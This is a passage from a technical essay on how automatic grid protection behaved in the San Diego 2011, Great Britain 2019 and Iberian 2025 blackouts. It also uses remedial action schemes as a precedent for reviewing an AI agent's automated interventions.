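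The area could not realistically have kept its power on alone. San Diego and Baja California lost about 6,400 MW of demand and had about 4,200 MW of their own generation running that day. That is a shortage of roughly 35%, even before counting generators that tripped during the disturbance, and well above the 25% that planners must now design load shedding to handle.

FERC and NERC mainly blamed poor planning and operators' limited view of neighbouring networks, which left the grid unprepared to lose even one line. The failure to study and coordinate the effects of protection systems and remedial action schemes also contributed. As a result, the official flow limits for both the Arizona line and Path 44 didn't account for the San Onofre scheme and were therefore invalid that day.

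According to the *San Diego Blackout Presentation* (2023), nobody monitored the scheme, and neither WECC nor California's grid operator knew it existed. Energy Policy Update's *FERC settles 3rd southwest blackout case* (2014) reports that investigators found Southern California Edison had violated NERC's standards by failing to coordinate the scheme adequately.

FERC (2012) describes the San Onofre scheme as a "Safety Net" and lists it separately from a remedial action scheme (RAS) that also operated that day. The San Onofre scheme appears to fit the current definition of a RAS, which includes schemes that reconfigure the network to limit extreme events. Judged by the four questions that owners now have to answer, it responded to the overload as designed, but the result was disastrous. A functional test would not have revealed this, because the problem was the separation's effect on San Diego.

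Under PRC-012-2, a reliability coordinator would now have to approve such a scheme and record it in a database, and planners would have to study its interactions. These requirements wouldn't have made up for the other failures in 2011, but the organisations overseeing the grid would at least have known that San Diego could be cut off automatically.

### Brazil, March 2018

At 3:48pm on 21 March 2018, a blackout cut off 27% of the demand on Brazil's national grid, according to Instituto Acende Brasil's *Programa Energia Transparente* (2018). The whole Northeast and part of the North lost power, and full restoration took six hours. Borges (2018) reports that the blackout affected 70 million people and traces it to the transmission line from Belo Monte, a very large hydroelectric station in the Amazon.

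When such a line fails, the power station is producing far more power than the remaining network can carry, and a scheme has to trip generators almost immediately. According to some accounts of the blackout, a scheme should have done this and did not. That would make it a failure of dependability, whereas the San Onofre scheme acted and left San Diego without enough power. The size of the blackout doesn't show what the scheme did, so a reviewer should check the Brazilian grid operator's disturbance report before using the case as a precedent.

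### Many schemes on one grid

Critics worry about the number of these schemes as well as the faults of individual ones. Owners propose each scheme separately, but a large disturbance can trigger several at once.

Suppose the scheme in the worked case trips 600 MW, and 200 MW of the replacement power reaches the city over a third line from another region. That line was already carrying 900 MW, so it now carries 1,100 MW. A second scheme disconnects customers because the line's flow is above its 1,000 MW limit. Both schemes have worked as designed, but customers have lost power after an outage that the first scheme was supposed to make harmless.

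The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of schemes. The 282 schemes that Henneberg and Erwin count on the western grid form 39,621 pairs. The schemes in most pairs are too far apart to affect each other, but planners have to work out which ones do, and a study of pairs would still miss a problem that arises only when three schemes act. The count across all regions doesn't show whether schemes are becoming more common, because the western figure is from 2016 and the others are mostly from 2013.

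The drafting team addressed this by giving the review to organisations with a wide view of the grid. Both the first approval and the five-year evaluation must consider interactions, and a neighbouring company can use the database to find out which schemes might affect it. This is a considerable improvement on 2011. But the standard doesn't prescribe a method for finding interactions or the number of combinations to study, so its value depends on the quality of the planners' models.

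MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, opposed the standard as drafted. It argued that schemes crossing several areas would be hard to oversee, and that coordinators and planners would duplicate each other's work. FERC replied that MISO itself considered these organisations best placed to do the job, and that other grid operators supported the standard.

MISO also wanted owners to renew each scheme every five years. FERC saw no need, because the five-year evaluation already leads to a decision to keep, change or retire the scheme. A late evaluation is a violation under the present rule but doesn't end the scheme's approval, whereas a renewal rule would end it unless someone made the case for keeping the scheme. Automatic expiry would also be risky, since the grid may depend on the scheme. Before it expired, operators would have to reduce the flow to a level that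 is safe without it.

General planning studies may also hide this dependence. NERC told FERC that planners must assume all schemes operate correctly when they assess the grid under its main planning standard. Other grid operators and a committee of New England states asked FERC to confirm this reading, but FERC declined to interpret the standard. If planners make this assumption, the consequences of a failed scheme appear mainly in the scheme's own evaluation, which considers one broken component at a time. Both studies could miss two schemes failing together because they share a data source or a software error.

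### The six questions

A remedial action scheme (RAS) is the closest precedent for an AI agent's larger interventions, such as tripping a power station or splitting a network, because owners have to justify each action before automating it.

1. What does it measure? It measures a short list of line positions, flows, voltages or other electrical quantities. The owner's documents identify each source, and the functional test includes all the inputs.
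2. What makes it act? It acts when a predetermined outage or condition occurs while it is armed. A reviewer can compare every trigger with its action, which isn't possible for an agent that works out its next step as it goes.
3. Which actions are open to it, and how large are they? The actions can be very large, but they are fixed in advance. The scheme in the worked case can trip 600 MW and do nothing else.
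4. How fast does it act, and can a person stop it? It usually acts too fast for anyone to intervene. Operators can disarm it or take it out of service beforehand, but only if they know about it.
5. What follows if it acts wrongly or fails to act, and what stands behind it? A false operation can disconnect healthy generators or customers, and a missed one can turn a routine outage into a cascade. Duplicate equipment or extra armed generation covers a single failed component. Load shedding may limit the damage after that, but it couldn't save San Diego in 2011.
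6. Who approves, tests and re-approves it, and who investigates afterwards? A reliability coordinator approves it, a planning coordinator re-evaluates it, and the owner tests it and investigates its operations. The owner has to send the coordinator the results of an investigation only when they identify a deficiency.

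## Great Britain, 9 August 2019: what each automatic control did

During the British power cut of 9 August 2019, transmission relays, load shedding, and protection inside power stations, small generators and trains all acted within about 90 seconds. The system operator, the regulator and a committee of government and industry each investigated. Their reports agree on the order of events but differ on some figures.

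### The grid before the lightning strike

It was an ordinary August afternoon, with demand at about 29,000 MW, wind supplying around 30% of the power, and about 210,000 megawatt-seconds of energy stored in the grid's spinning machines. National Grid ESO had prepared for a sudden loss of 1,000 MW. It held 1,022 MW of primary response, which is extra power that must arrive automatically within ten seconds, and 1,314 MW of secondary response, which must arrive within thirty seconds and last for half an hour.

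This was enough for a loss of that size. On 1 July, the undersea link from Belgium failed while importing 1,000 MW. Demand, inertia and response were all close to their levels on 9 August, and frequency stayed above 49.5 Hz.

### Why small generators disconnect themselves

Small generators on local distribution networks were a weak point in the preparations. Their loss-of-mains protection disconnects them when they appear to be cut off from the main grid. Without it, a wind farm in a section isolated by a fault could keep the wires live with nobody controlling their voltage or frequency, which would endanger repair crews and equipment.

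One type of loss-of-mains relay measures the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF). An isolated section of network has little inertia, and its generation rarely matches its demand, so its frequency changes quickly. Many older relays tripped at 0.125 Hz per second. Vector shift relays detect a sudden jump in the timing of the voltage wave, which often occurs when a section of network separates. A typical setting was 6 degrees, or a third of a millisecond. According to National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), about 2,000 MW of small generators had RoCoF relays with the sensitive 0.125 Hz per second setting, and about 8,500 MW had vector shift relays.

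Both types can also trip when the generator is still connected to the main grid. The sudden loss of a large power station makes frequency fall quickly everywhere, and a short circuit on a transmission line shifts the voltage wave for many kilometres around.

National Grid ESO knew this and tried to keep any single loss too small to trigger the RoCoF relays. With 210,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, the calculated trigger was a loss of 1,050 MW, only 50 MW more than the loss the operator had prepared for. If the estimate of stored energy was 5% too high, there was no margin.

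The estimate did not have a strong basis. Customers' motors also contribute to inertia. Ofgem found that National Grid ESO modelled this contribution from eight sample events in 2016/17, when demand and inertia were higher. National Grid ESO checked the model against later events, but Ofgem expected a much larger and more recent sample, continuous updates and an adequate margin for error.

### Second by second

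The table combines times and figures from National Grid ESO and Ofgem. Times are in seconds after the lightning strike, at 4:52:33pm.

| Time (s) | What happened | Loss (MW) | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lightning causes a short circuit on a 400 kV line north of London | – | 0 |
| 0.07 | Relays have disconnected the line at both ends | – | 0 |
| Under 1 | Small generators trip on vector shift | 150 | 150 |
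| 0.2–0.3 | Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm cuts its output | 737 | 887 |
| About 1 | Steam turbine trips at Little Barford, a gas-fired power station | 244 | 1,131 |
| About 1 | Small generators trip on RoCoF | 350–430 | 1,481–1,561 |
| 25 | Frequency stops falling, at 49.1 Hz | – | 1,481–1,561 |
| 37–67 | Generation falls or demand rises, for unknown reasons | 100 | 1,581–1,661 |
| 58 | First gas turbine trips at Little Barford | 210 | 1,791–1,871 |
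| About 67 | Small generators trip at 49 Hz | 200 | 1,991–2,071 |
| 76 | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz and load shedding starts | – | 1,991–2,071 |

Within about a second, the loss was larger than the grid was prepared for. Hornsea 1 and the steam turbine together had supplied 981 MW. Losing that much alone would have lowered frequency by 0.117 Hz per second, just under the setting of the RoCoF relays, but the 150 MW lost to vector shift raised the rate to 0.135 Hz per second, just over it. These are averages, and the rate varies from place to place, but they suggest that the vector shift trips helped set off the larger group of RoCoF trips.

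Even so, frequency stopped falling after 25 seconds because response providers had delivered about 850 MW and demand had fallen by about 630 MW as motors slowed down (Bialek, 2020, *What does the power outage on 9 August 2019 tell us*). Together these come to 1,480 MW, almost exactly the amount lost.

Frequency had recovered to 49.2 Hz when the next losses began. These totalled 510 MW, and the response was already in use. At 48.8 Hz, load-shedding relays disconnected 1.15 million customers, and frequency was back above that level within 0.2 seconds. Staff at Little Barford shut down the second gas turbine nine seconds later, which removed another 187 MW. Control room staff called on a further 1,240 MW from other providers, and frequency returned to 50 Hz less than five minutes after the strike.

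### Controls that worked

The relays on the transmission line worked correctly, opening the breakers at the two ends in 70 and 74 milliseconds, within the Grid Code limit of 80. Another automatic control reclosed the line 20 seconds later, because a lightning fault usually leaves no lasting damage. Near the fault, voltage on the struck conductor fell by about half for a tenth of a second, a disturbance that large power stations are required to withstand. Less than two minutes earlier, lightning had tripped a line in Northumberland without causing any loss of generation.

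Load shedding also achieved its purpose, stopping the fall in frequency at the first of its nine stages. All customers had power again within 45 minutes. Ofgem estimates that the distribution companies disconnected about 4% of demand instead of the intended 5%. It thinks this was mainly because some relays would have operated only at a slightly lower frequency, which was within their permitted margin of error.

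Some protection inside the power stations also worked. It shut down Little Barford's first gas turbine because steam pressure was too high, and Hornsea's turbines to avoid damage from excessive current. The faults that led to the high pressure and current were elsewhere in each station.

### Settings that were wrong for the system

Frequency was falling faster than 0.125 Hz per second and the voltage wave had jumped, so the loss-of-mains relays generally disconnected generators as their settings required. E3C therefore describes the RoCoF protection as having worked as intended. Ofgem calls the same trips unnecessary, which is also fair, because the generators were still connected to the main grid and disconnecting them made the shortage worse. The settings dated from a time when small generators supplied little of the country's power.

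The trips at 49 Hz have a similar history. Bialek explains that in the early 2000s distribution companies wanted wind turbines to disconnect at that frequency during any large disturbance, because there were too few to matter to the national balance. These disconnections later contributed to a European disturbance in 2006 and a British power cut in May 2008. In August 2010, a change to the Distribution Code, the technical rules for local networks, lowered the setting to 47 Hz for generators larger than 5 MW, but generators still tripped at 49 Hz in August 2019.

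Ofgem considers it possible that some owners never made the change. It also received information that manufacturers had programmed some inverters, the power electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, to cut output when frequency drops. The distribution company and the generator's owner might both be unaware of such a setting, and an inspector who checked only the separate protection relay would not find it.

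The 200 MW in the table is a net figure. Some customers' equipment also disconnected at 49 Hz, which offset part of the lost generation, so considerably more than 200 MW of small generation may have disconnected.

### The stranded trains

The worst disruption was on the railways, although the overhead lines north of London never lost power. About 60 electric trains run by Govia Thameslink Railway shut down when frequency fell below 49 Hz, where it stayed for 16 seconds. Siemens, which built the trains, had relied on a note in a European standard that permits trains to disconnect at this level. According to Govia, the trains' technical specification required them to keep running for short periods down to 48.5 Hz.

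The trains should then have been easy to restart, but about half locked out and needed a technician with a laptop. Siemens confirmed that this was not intended. On trains with older software, a driver could clear the lockout in about ten minutes by switching the batteries off and on, but a recent update had removed that option. Govia had 17 technicians available when the trains stopped, for about 30 trains spread over a wide area. Ofgem gives lower figures than Govia, with 29 trains stranded and 22 of them locked out.

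Passengers had to leave trains on the track, and St Pancras and King's Cross stations closed for several hours. Train companies cancelled 371 services, cut short 220 and ran 873 late. The trains shut down as they were set to do, although the setting was poorly chosen. Most of the disruption came from the lockout, which was a malfunction, and the update that made it harder to clear. Ofgem concluded that the trains would not have caused such disruption if they had reset automatically when frequency recovered.

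As with the railway, an oil refinery's own protection did more harm than the power cut. Its safety systems detected the low frequency and shut down the plant, which took several weeks to return to full operation.

### Equipment that malfunctioned

Hornsea 1, a wind farm 120 km off the Yorkshire coast, was still under construction and producing 799 MW. When the lightning fault lowered the voltage at its grid connection, its control system at first responded correctly by supplying reactive power to raise the voltage. It then overshot, and the wind farm began to alternate between supplying and absorbing reactive power in growing swings.

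Voltage on the cables between the turbines fell from 34 kV to about 20 kV, which at constant power increases current by 70%. Protection against excessive current shut down all the turbines in two of the wind farm's three sections within about a tenth of a second. Ørsted, which operates Hornsea 1, traced the swings to a poorly damped electrical resonance, an oscillation that the control system should have suppressed. Two pieces of equipment were out of service, which weakened the wind farm's internal network and contributed to the problem.

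Ten minutes before the strike, a 2% change in voltage had set off a similar oscillation, which died away without any loss of output. Ørsted found this warning in its records during the investigation.

At Little Barford, three sensors measured the speed of the steam turbine. After the lightning fault, their readings differed by more than the control system allowed, so the system shut the turbine down. This protects an expensive machine, but here it removed 244 MW from the grid. The steam should then have bypassed the turbine and gone straight to the condenser. Instead, pressure built up until the first gas turbine tripped automatically and staff shut down the second.

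### What nobody could explain

Investigators never established why the speed readings differed. Ofgem's preliminary view was that the lightning fault had affected them. RWE, the station's owner, has since adjusted the measurement tolerances, balanced the steam flows and used spare pressure capacity. It told E3C that a similar event would not trip the station again. That may well be true, but the changes address only the symptoms, because the cause is still unknown.

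The reports also differ on the unexplained 100 MW. National Grid ESO modelled it as a slight fall in output across many generators, E3C attributed it to small generators, and Ofgem reported only that the operator could not identify the source.

The largest gap concerns load shedding. By Ofgem's count, the distribution companies disconnected 892 MW of demand, but demand on the transmission network fell by only 350 MW. The difference of roughly 550 MW is probably small generation that was disconnected along with its feeders. But Ofgem describes the 892 MW as net demand, which should already account for generation on those feeders, so some of the missing generation may have tripped elsewhere. E3C does not rule out another, unidentified mechanism.

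Better records might have settled these questions. Most distribution companies stored generation data only every half hour, too infrequently to show an event that lasts 90 seconds. The companies could account for 462 MW of lost small generation, but Ofgem estimates the total at 1,300 to 1,500 MW. Small generators may therefore have lost more power than the 1,378 MW that Hornsea 1 and Little Barford lost together.

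### Did protection misoperate?

After lightning struck, relays on the transmission network cleared the fault on time, and many of the devices that made the event worse were not faulty. A common short account, that lightning struck and protection misoperated, is misleading because it suggests that those relays failed and that the solution is to repair or replace faulty devices.

Under the North American definition, a loss-of-mains relay that disconnects a generator from a healthy grid would probably count as an unnecessary trip, so the word "misoperation" is partly right. But a workbench test would have found no fault in the relay, as with the one at Sammis in 2003.

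Vector shift, RoCoF and 49 Hz settings accounted for 700 to 780 MW, more than a third, of the generation lost before load shedding began. Malfunctions at Hornsea 1 and in the Little Barford steam turbine accounted for 981 MW. The gas turbine that tripped as a consequence accounted for another 210 MW. The malfunctions came first, and without them the grid would have lost about 150 MW from the lightning strike.

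If none of the small generators had tripped on these settings, there would probably have been a serious disturbance but no power cut. The loss would have been about 1,290 MW, including the unexplained 100 MW. A rough calculation using Bialek's figures for response and demand suggests that frequency would then have settled at around 49.4 Hz. It might have settled somewhat lower, because some response arrives only as frequency falls further, but it would still have been well above 48.8 Hz.

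### One event or three?

National Grid ESO treated the loss of Hornsea 1, the loss of Little Barford and the vector shift trips as three separate events that happened to coincide. The security standard required it to prepare for only one at a time. On this view, the power cut was extremely bad luck, and more protection against such coincidences might not be worth the cost.

But all three began within about a second of the same lightning strike, which disturbed the voltage at each. Bialek accepts that the grid responded to the failure of two power stations as its designers intended, but he argues that rapid change has made hidden common-mode failures more likely. He suggests that adding a margin to the N-1 rule, which assumes that separate failures rarely coincide, might be prudent.

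Ofgem found another reason to doubt the bad-luck explanation. If a fault had hit two circuits of one line in Yorkshire that afternoon, it would have disconnected a group of power stations near Saltend that were exporting 969 MW. It would also have tripped small generators on vector shift, and the combined loss would have triggered the RoCoF relays. Ofgem put the total loss at 1,600 MW or more, enough to risk a similar power cut without a fault at any power station.

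National Grid ESO's policy was to cover this combination only in periods of higher risk or when the cost seemed reasonable. Ofgem found no operator breach that contributed to the power cut, but criticised the operator for not raising the problem of small generators more actively.

### Checks that were too weak

Ørsted had not finished proving that Hornsea 1 met the Grid Code, which requires a power station to stay connected through a transmission fault and recover at least 90% of its output within half a second. After 14 meetings with Ørsted and a review of its simulations, National Grid ESO concluded that the design complied and let the wind farm export power on an interim basis. The remaining steps included checking the simulation models against the results of physical tests.

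Ofgem concluded that the operator had relied heavily on Hornsea's self-certification, despite the complexity of the connection. At Little Barford, the operator had accepted RWE's assurance that a major refurbishment in 2011/12 had not affected the station's ability to withstand faults, and nobody tested this independently. The Grid Code made generators responsible for showing that they complied, so the operator had followed the rules, but Ofgem judged that the rules might need strengthening.

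Ørsted's modelling with the turbine manufacturer had also suggested that voltage control would perform poorly once the wind farm reached its full 1,200 MW, but Ørsted did not tell National Grid ESO. The manufacturer had prepared a software update, which Ørsted planned to install on 13 August (according to Ofgem) or 14 August (according to E3C). Ørsted installed it on 10 August, the day after the power cut. No simulation had predicted a problem at 799 MW, but if National Grid ESO had known about the defect, it could have asked for an earlier update or limited the wind farm's output.

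During the recovery, Hornsea 1's operator did not tell the control room directly that the wind farm had lost 737 MW, and began restarting it without coordination while control room staff were still rebalancing the grid. National Grid ESO later allowed both power stations to reconnect before anyone had fully established what had gone wrong.

The companies paid to provide backup power also delivered less than required. Ofgem found shortfalls of 17% in primary response and 14% in secondary response. National Grid ESO reported shortfalls of 11% and 12%, but its figures covered only the 91% of response it had been able to check. The two disagree most about mandatory response, which large generators have to provide under the Grid Code. National Grid ESO reported that they delivered slightly more than required, whereas Ofgem put their shortfall at about 25%.

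Ofgem did not believe that full delivery would have prevented load shedding. The 17% shortfall was about 174 MW, while the grid lost 510 MW in the second fall. The larger concern is that the operator could not show it had a robust way to verify the service, which cost £132 million in 2018/19. Load shedding also disconnected some providers, so they could not help with the recovery.

### The loss-of-mains programme

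The industry already knew about the sensitive relays. A 2014 rule change had required the larger of the small generators to adjust their RoCoF settings, and in 2019 network companies were starting the Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme to deal with the remaining generators. After the power cut, Ofgem and E3C asked the companies to review the programme's timetable and consider widening its scope.

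The programme paid owners to change their settings. Utility Week, a trade magazine, reports that the RoCoF threshold rose from 0.125 to 1 Hz per second, with a half-second delay, and that generators were to stop using vector shift. The change increases security but reduces dependability somewhat, since the relays may now detect a real separation late or miss it.

The programme cost little compared with what the operator was already spending on the problem. National Grid ESO's *Window One Report* describes a first round of 1,933 approved applications, covering 4,352 MW, for about £6 million in payments, or roughly £1,400 per megawatt. According to Utility Week, the operator was spending £150 million to £200 million a year to keep the sensitive relays from tripping. Much of the difficulty was in reaching thousands of owners. By the time of the *ALoMCP window five report*, distribution companies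 had contacted more than 11,000 sites and approved a fast track for 49 sites with the most sensitive settings, at an extra cost of £245,000. The lower RoCoF risk was still not enough to reduce operating costs.

Electricity North West's *Accelerated loss of mains (LoM) change programme* explains that existing generators with loss-of-mains protection had to meet the same standard as new ones by September 2022. SP Energy Networks' *Accelerated Loss of Mains Change Programme* states that funding has closed, but that owners must still declare whether they comply and could face enforcement if they don't. Some relays may therefore still have the wrong setting, even though the deadline has passed.

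The new settings have made lower inertia much less risky. At today's minimum inertia of 102,000 megawatt-seconds, it would take a loss of 4,080 MW to trigger a relay set at 1 Hz per second, compared with 510 MW for one set at 0.125 Hz per second. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) lists the programme among the significant advances of recent years.

### Payments and later reviews

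Hornsea 1's owner and RWE each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a fund run for the energy industry. The two distribution companies that had reconnected customers too early contributed a combined £1.5 million, bringing the total to £10.5 million. The payments were voluntary, and Ofgem made no formal legal finding. Ofgem traced the early reconnections to the configuration of the companies' operational systems, which makes them a fault of automation.

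Ofgem recommended nine actions, including tougher compliance tests for complex power stations, better real-time data on small generators and a review of the security standard. The review led to an annual report in which the system operator sets out which frequency risks it will pay to cover and why. According to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026), Ofgem approved the first four editions but declined to approve the 2025 edition in December 2025. It then suspended the 2026 edition, because the revised 2025 report was due only a day before it, and asked for the next one by 1 April 2027. Ofgem approved the 2025 policy in May 2026 after receiving more evidence, according to its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*.

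Under that policy, NESO covers the loss of any single large unit, but it does not take extra action to cover every case in which such a loss coincides with vector shift trips or another large loss. Britain has changed the relays and bought faster response, but it has not paid for full protection against a coincidence like that of 9 August. That decision about cost is defensible if the estimates of how rarely such events happen are sound.

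Bell was not fully convinced by the evidence for those estimates. In NESO's simulation of the 2019 event, frequency fell faster and much lower than it had in reality, and the report did not make the reason clear. An overly pessimistic model is safer than an optimistic one, but the mismatch makes the model harder to trust. In its supplementary report of March 2026, NESO replied that its simulations closely match measurements from real events, including the initial rate of fall and the lowest frequency.

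Bell also found that some of the weaknesses of 2019 remained. He asked NESO to investigate how often generators, batteries and links to other countries still disconnect during disturbances, and to obtain reliable data on small generators at every point where local networks meet the transmission grid. He considered the operator's legal duties so unclear that a future inquiry might be unable to decide whether the operator had met them. He also recommended better control of software updates at power stations and other providers, where Hornsea's missing update had already shown the risk.

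## Spain and Portugal 2025, and data centres that disconnect together

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with high voltage, a problem that load shedding can't fix. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. As in Britain in 2019, many generators disconnected because of how people had set their protection. But the Spanish grid also needed more automation than it had, because control room staff had to switch some of the most important voltage equipment by hand.

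ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from Europe's grid operators and regulators, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), several factors combined to cause the collapse. The panel did not assign legal responsibility.

### Why voltage rises when less power flows

A transmission line produces a roughly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Suppose a 400 kV line produces 60 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and absorbs the same amount when it carries 500 MW. At 250 MW it absorbs a quarter as much, 15 Mvar, and the surplus of 45 Mvar raises the voltage around it.

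Voltage in Spain rose for a second reason when generation fell. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that halved its output absorbed half as much reactive power, and one that tripped absorbed none.

A rough formula gives the effect on voltage:

voltage change (%) ≈ 100 × change in reactive power / short-circuit power

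Short-circuit power measures how strong the grid is at a point. Suppose a substation has a short-circuit power of 5,000 megavolt-amperes and three solar farms nearby, each producing 500 MW and absorbing 100 Mvar. Losing one farm raises the voltage by about 2%, or 8 kV on a 400 kV network. The farms' relays trip at 432, 436 and 440 kV. When the voltage drifts up to 432 kV, the first farm trips, which raises the voltage to 440 kV. The other two farms then trip, and the voltage reaches about 456 kV.

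If the two remaining farms had each been able to absorb another 50 Mvar, the voltage would have stayed at 432 kV and neither would have tripped. Inverters can absorb reactive power within limits, and Portugal requires its wind and solar plants to do so.

### The half hour before the collapse

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that wind and solar plants were supplying around 70% of Spain's generation, and that most of them were in the south-west. Only ten conventional power stations, fewer than usual, were continuously adjusting their reactive power to control voltage. Reactive power has to come from nearby, but few of these stations were close to the solar farms.

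At 12:03, power and voltage began to swing back and forth about 0.6 times a second. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by Spain's transmission operator, Red Eléctrica, traces the swings to a solar plant in Badajoz and suggests that the plant's controls malfunctioned. At 12:19, a slower swing began between Iberia and the rest of the continent. Red Eléctrica reconnected transmission lines, cut exports to France and Portugal, and switched the direct-current link with France to a constant flow. These measures damped the swings but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

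Voltage had been low during the swings, so staff disconnected several shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and so lower voltage. At 12:22 they began reconnecting them. They also decided to start a gas-fired power station in Andalusia for extra voltage control. The station needed an hour and a half to start, but the grid collapsed about ten minutes later.

Between 11:04 and 11:09 that morning, voltage rose by about 30 kV at some substations, and transformers supplying the railway near Zaragoza disconnected even though transmission voltage was within its limits. Red Eléctrica later described this as a possible prelude to what happened at other substations.

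### From the first trips to separation

The table draws on the panel's findings and on the account of them in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

| Time | What happened | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; small wind and solar plants trip or cut output; local networks draw 317 MW more | 208 from small plants |
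| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection trips a transformer near Granada | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants trip at two substations near Badajoz | 727 |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding starts | Cascade continues |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open | – |
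| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | – |

The three main trips removed 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. Each trip reduced reactive power absorption and line flow, so voltage rose and more generators tripped. Portugal lost no generation until after 12:33:18.

Investigators still can't explain many of the trips. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes this to poor data on small generators, which also hampered the British investigation. Rooftop solar panels probably account for part of the 317 MW, because inverter manufacturers' data show that panels disconnected as voltage rose.

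Low inertia did not cause the blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

### Why load shedding could not help

Once enough generators had tripped, frequency fell and the load-shedding relays operated. The panel found that the relays performed as the rules required, disconnecting pumps and then districts in both countries. But shedding load addressed only the shortage of power, while high voltage continued to trip more generators.

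Load shedding also tends to raise voltage, because it disconnects motors that absorb reactive power and leaves the lines that supplied them carrying less power. In the earlier example, cutting off a district that absorbs 100 Mvar would raise the voltage by 8 kV, the same as losing a solar farm. Bialek concludes that shedding had this effect on 28 April. The panel's diagram of causes lists a further loss of reactive power absorption by load as well as by generators. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, warns that load shedding can accelerate a collapse on any grid with weak voltage control, but it presents this as a general observation, not a finding about Spain.

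When load shedding began at 12:33:19, voltage was already rising steeply and Iberia was losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid. Shedding therefore probably sped up a collapse that had started without it. The direct-current link also made matters worse, because it kept exporting power to France while frequency in Spain was falling for lack of power. Operators had set the link to a constant flow to damp the earlier swings.

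The panel recommends that defence plans also respond to fast changes in voltage. Europe's rules for classifying incidents can also miss fast events, because they count high voltage as a violation only after it has lasted 30 seconds. A section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) states that voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of normal for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal did not count as a violation.

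### Protection that tripped too early

The panel found that many protection settings either violated the applicable requirements or met them but did not suit the grid's needs. Checking compliance would have solved only the first problem.

According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, at least ten trips did not comply with the requirements. Some relays acted instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief voltage rise pass. Some measured voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid, where it could be quite different.

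The trip near Granada shows why the measuring point matters. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives the voltage on the transmission side of the transformer as 417.9 kV, well within the Spanish limit of 435 kV. The relay that tripped was on the lower-voltage side, which normally runs at 220 kV. Transformer taps adjust the voltage ratio between the two sides, but they move slowly. If the taps are set to turn 375 kV into 220 kV, a quick rise to 417.9 kV on the transmission side produces about 245 kV on the lower side, the top of its permitted range. Control room staff watching only the transmission voltage would see nothing wrong. *The Iberian Blackout (2025)* also attributes the cascade to high voltage at collector substations, which connect groups of renewable plants to the grid.

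Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A plant could therefore comply with the rules and still trip as soon as the voltage passed the network's limit, or 5 kV above it. Under the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe, the same plants would have had a margin of 15 or 20 kV.

The panel wants grid operators to check generators' settings and to investigate every unexpected trip in normal operation. Investigating trips could have helped on the day of the blackout, since the railway transformers had tripped more than an hour before it.

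### Reactors that waited for a person

At 12:32, Red Eléctrica had connected about 58% of its shunt reactor capacity. The rest could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to choose a reactor, check the effect and switch it by hand. Iberia began to separate only 22 seconds after the first large trip.

EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, mainly of reactors and lines, that affected voltage. It notes that so many actions can make it harder for staff to keep track of the grid's state and can outpace software that recalculates the risks only every five or ten minutes.

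Automatic switching of reactors is established technology. A simple local control measures voltage and connects a reactor when voltage stays too high for a set time. France uses automatic switching on about half of its equipment of this kind. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse.

Red Eléctrica's swings, at 0.6 a second, raise and lower voltage in less than two seconds, so a device that reacted instantly might repeatedly connect and disconnect its reactor. A delay of several seconds would avoid this and still leave time to act, because voltage rose for almost a minute before the Granada trip.

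The panel recommends automating the reactors. Its simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, though they don't prove that automatic reactors alone would have been enough. Many solar and wind plants also had inverters that could have helped to hold the voltage automatically, but Spain's rules kept them at a fixed power factor.

### Where Red Eléctrica disagrees

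Red Eléctrica puts most of the responsibility on conventional power stations, which must regulate voltage under Spanish rules. It maintains that the grid fully complied with its procedures at noon and that what followed was unpredictable. Red Eléctrica (2025) also states that its reactors operated correctly, and that such static equipment can't replace the continuous control that generators should have provided.

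The panel's findings support part of this. Several large conventional generators delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. But the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for falling short. A reactor does switch in one large step and can't follow voltage as smoothly as a generator. That is a reason to have both, but it doesn't explain why almost half of the reactor capacity was idle as voltage rose.

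Critics question whether Red Eléctrica had scheduled enough power stations. The evening before the blackout, a power station in Andalusia dropped out of the plan. Another replaced it overnight, but the next morning Red Eléctrica decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI found that the number of units scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own some of the power stations in question, paid for EPRI's review. The Spanish government's inquiry, which reported in June 2025, also found planning failures (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*).

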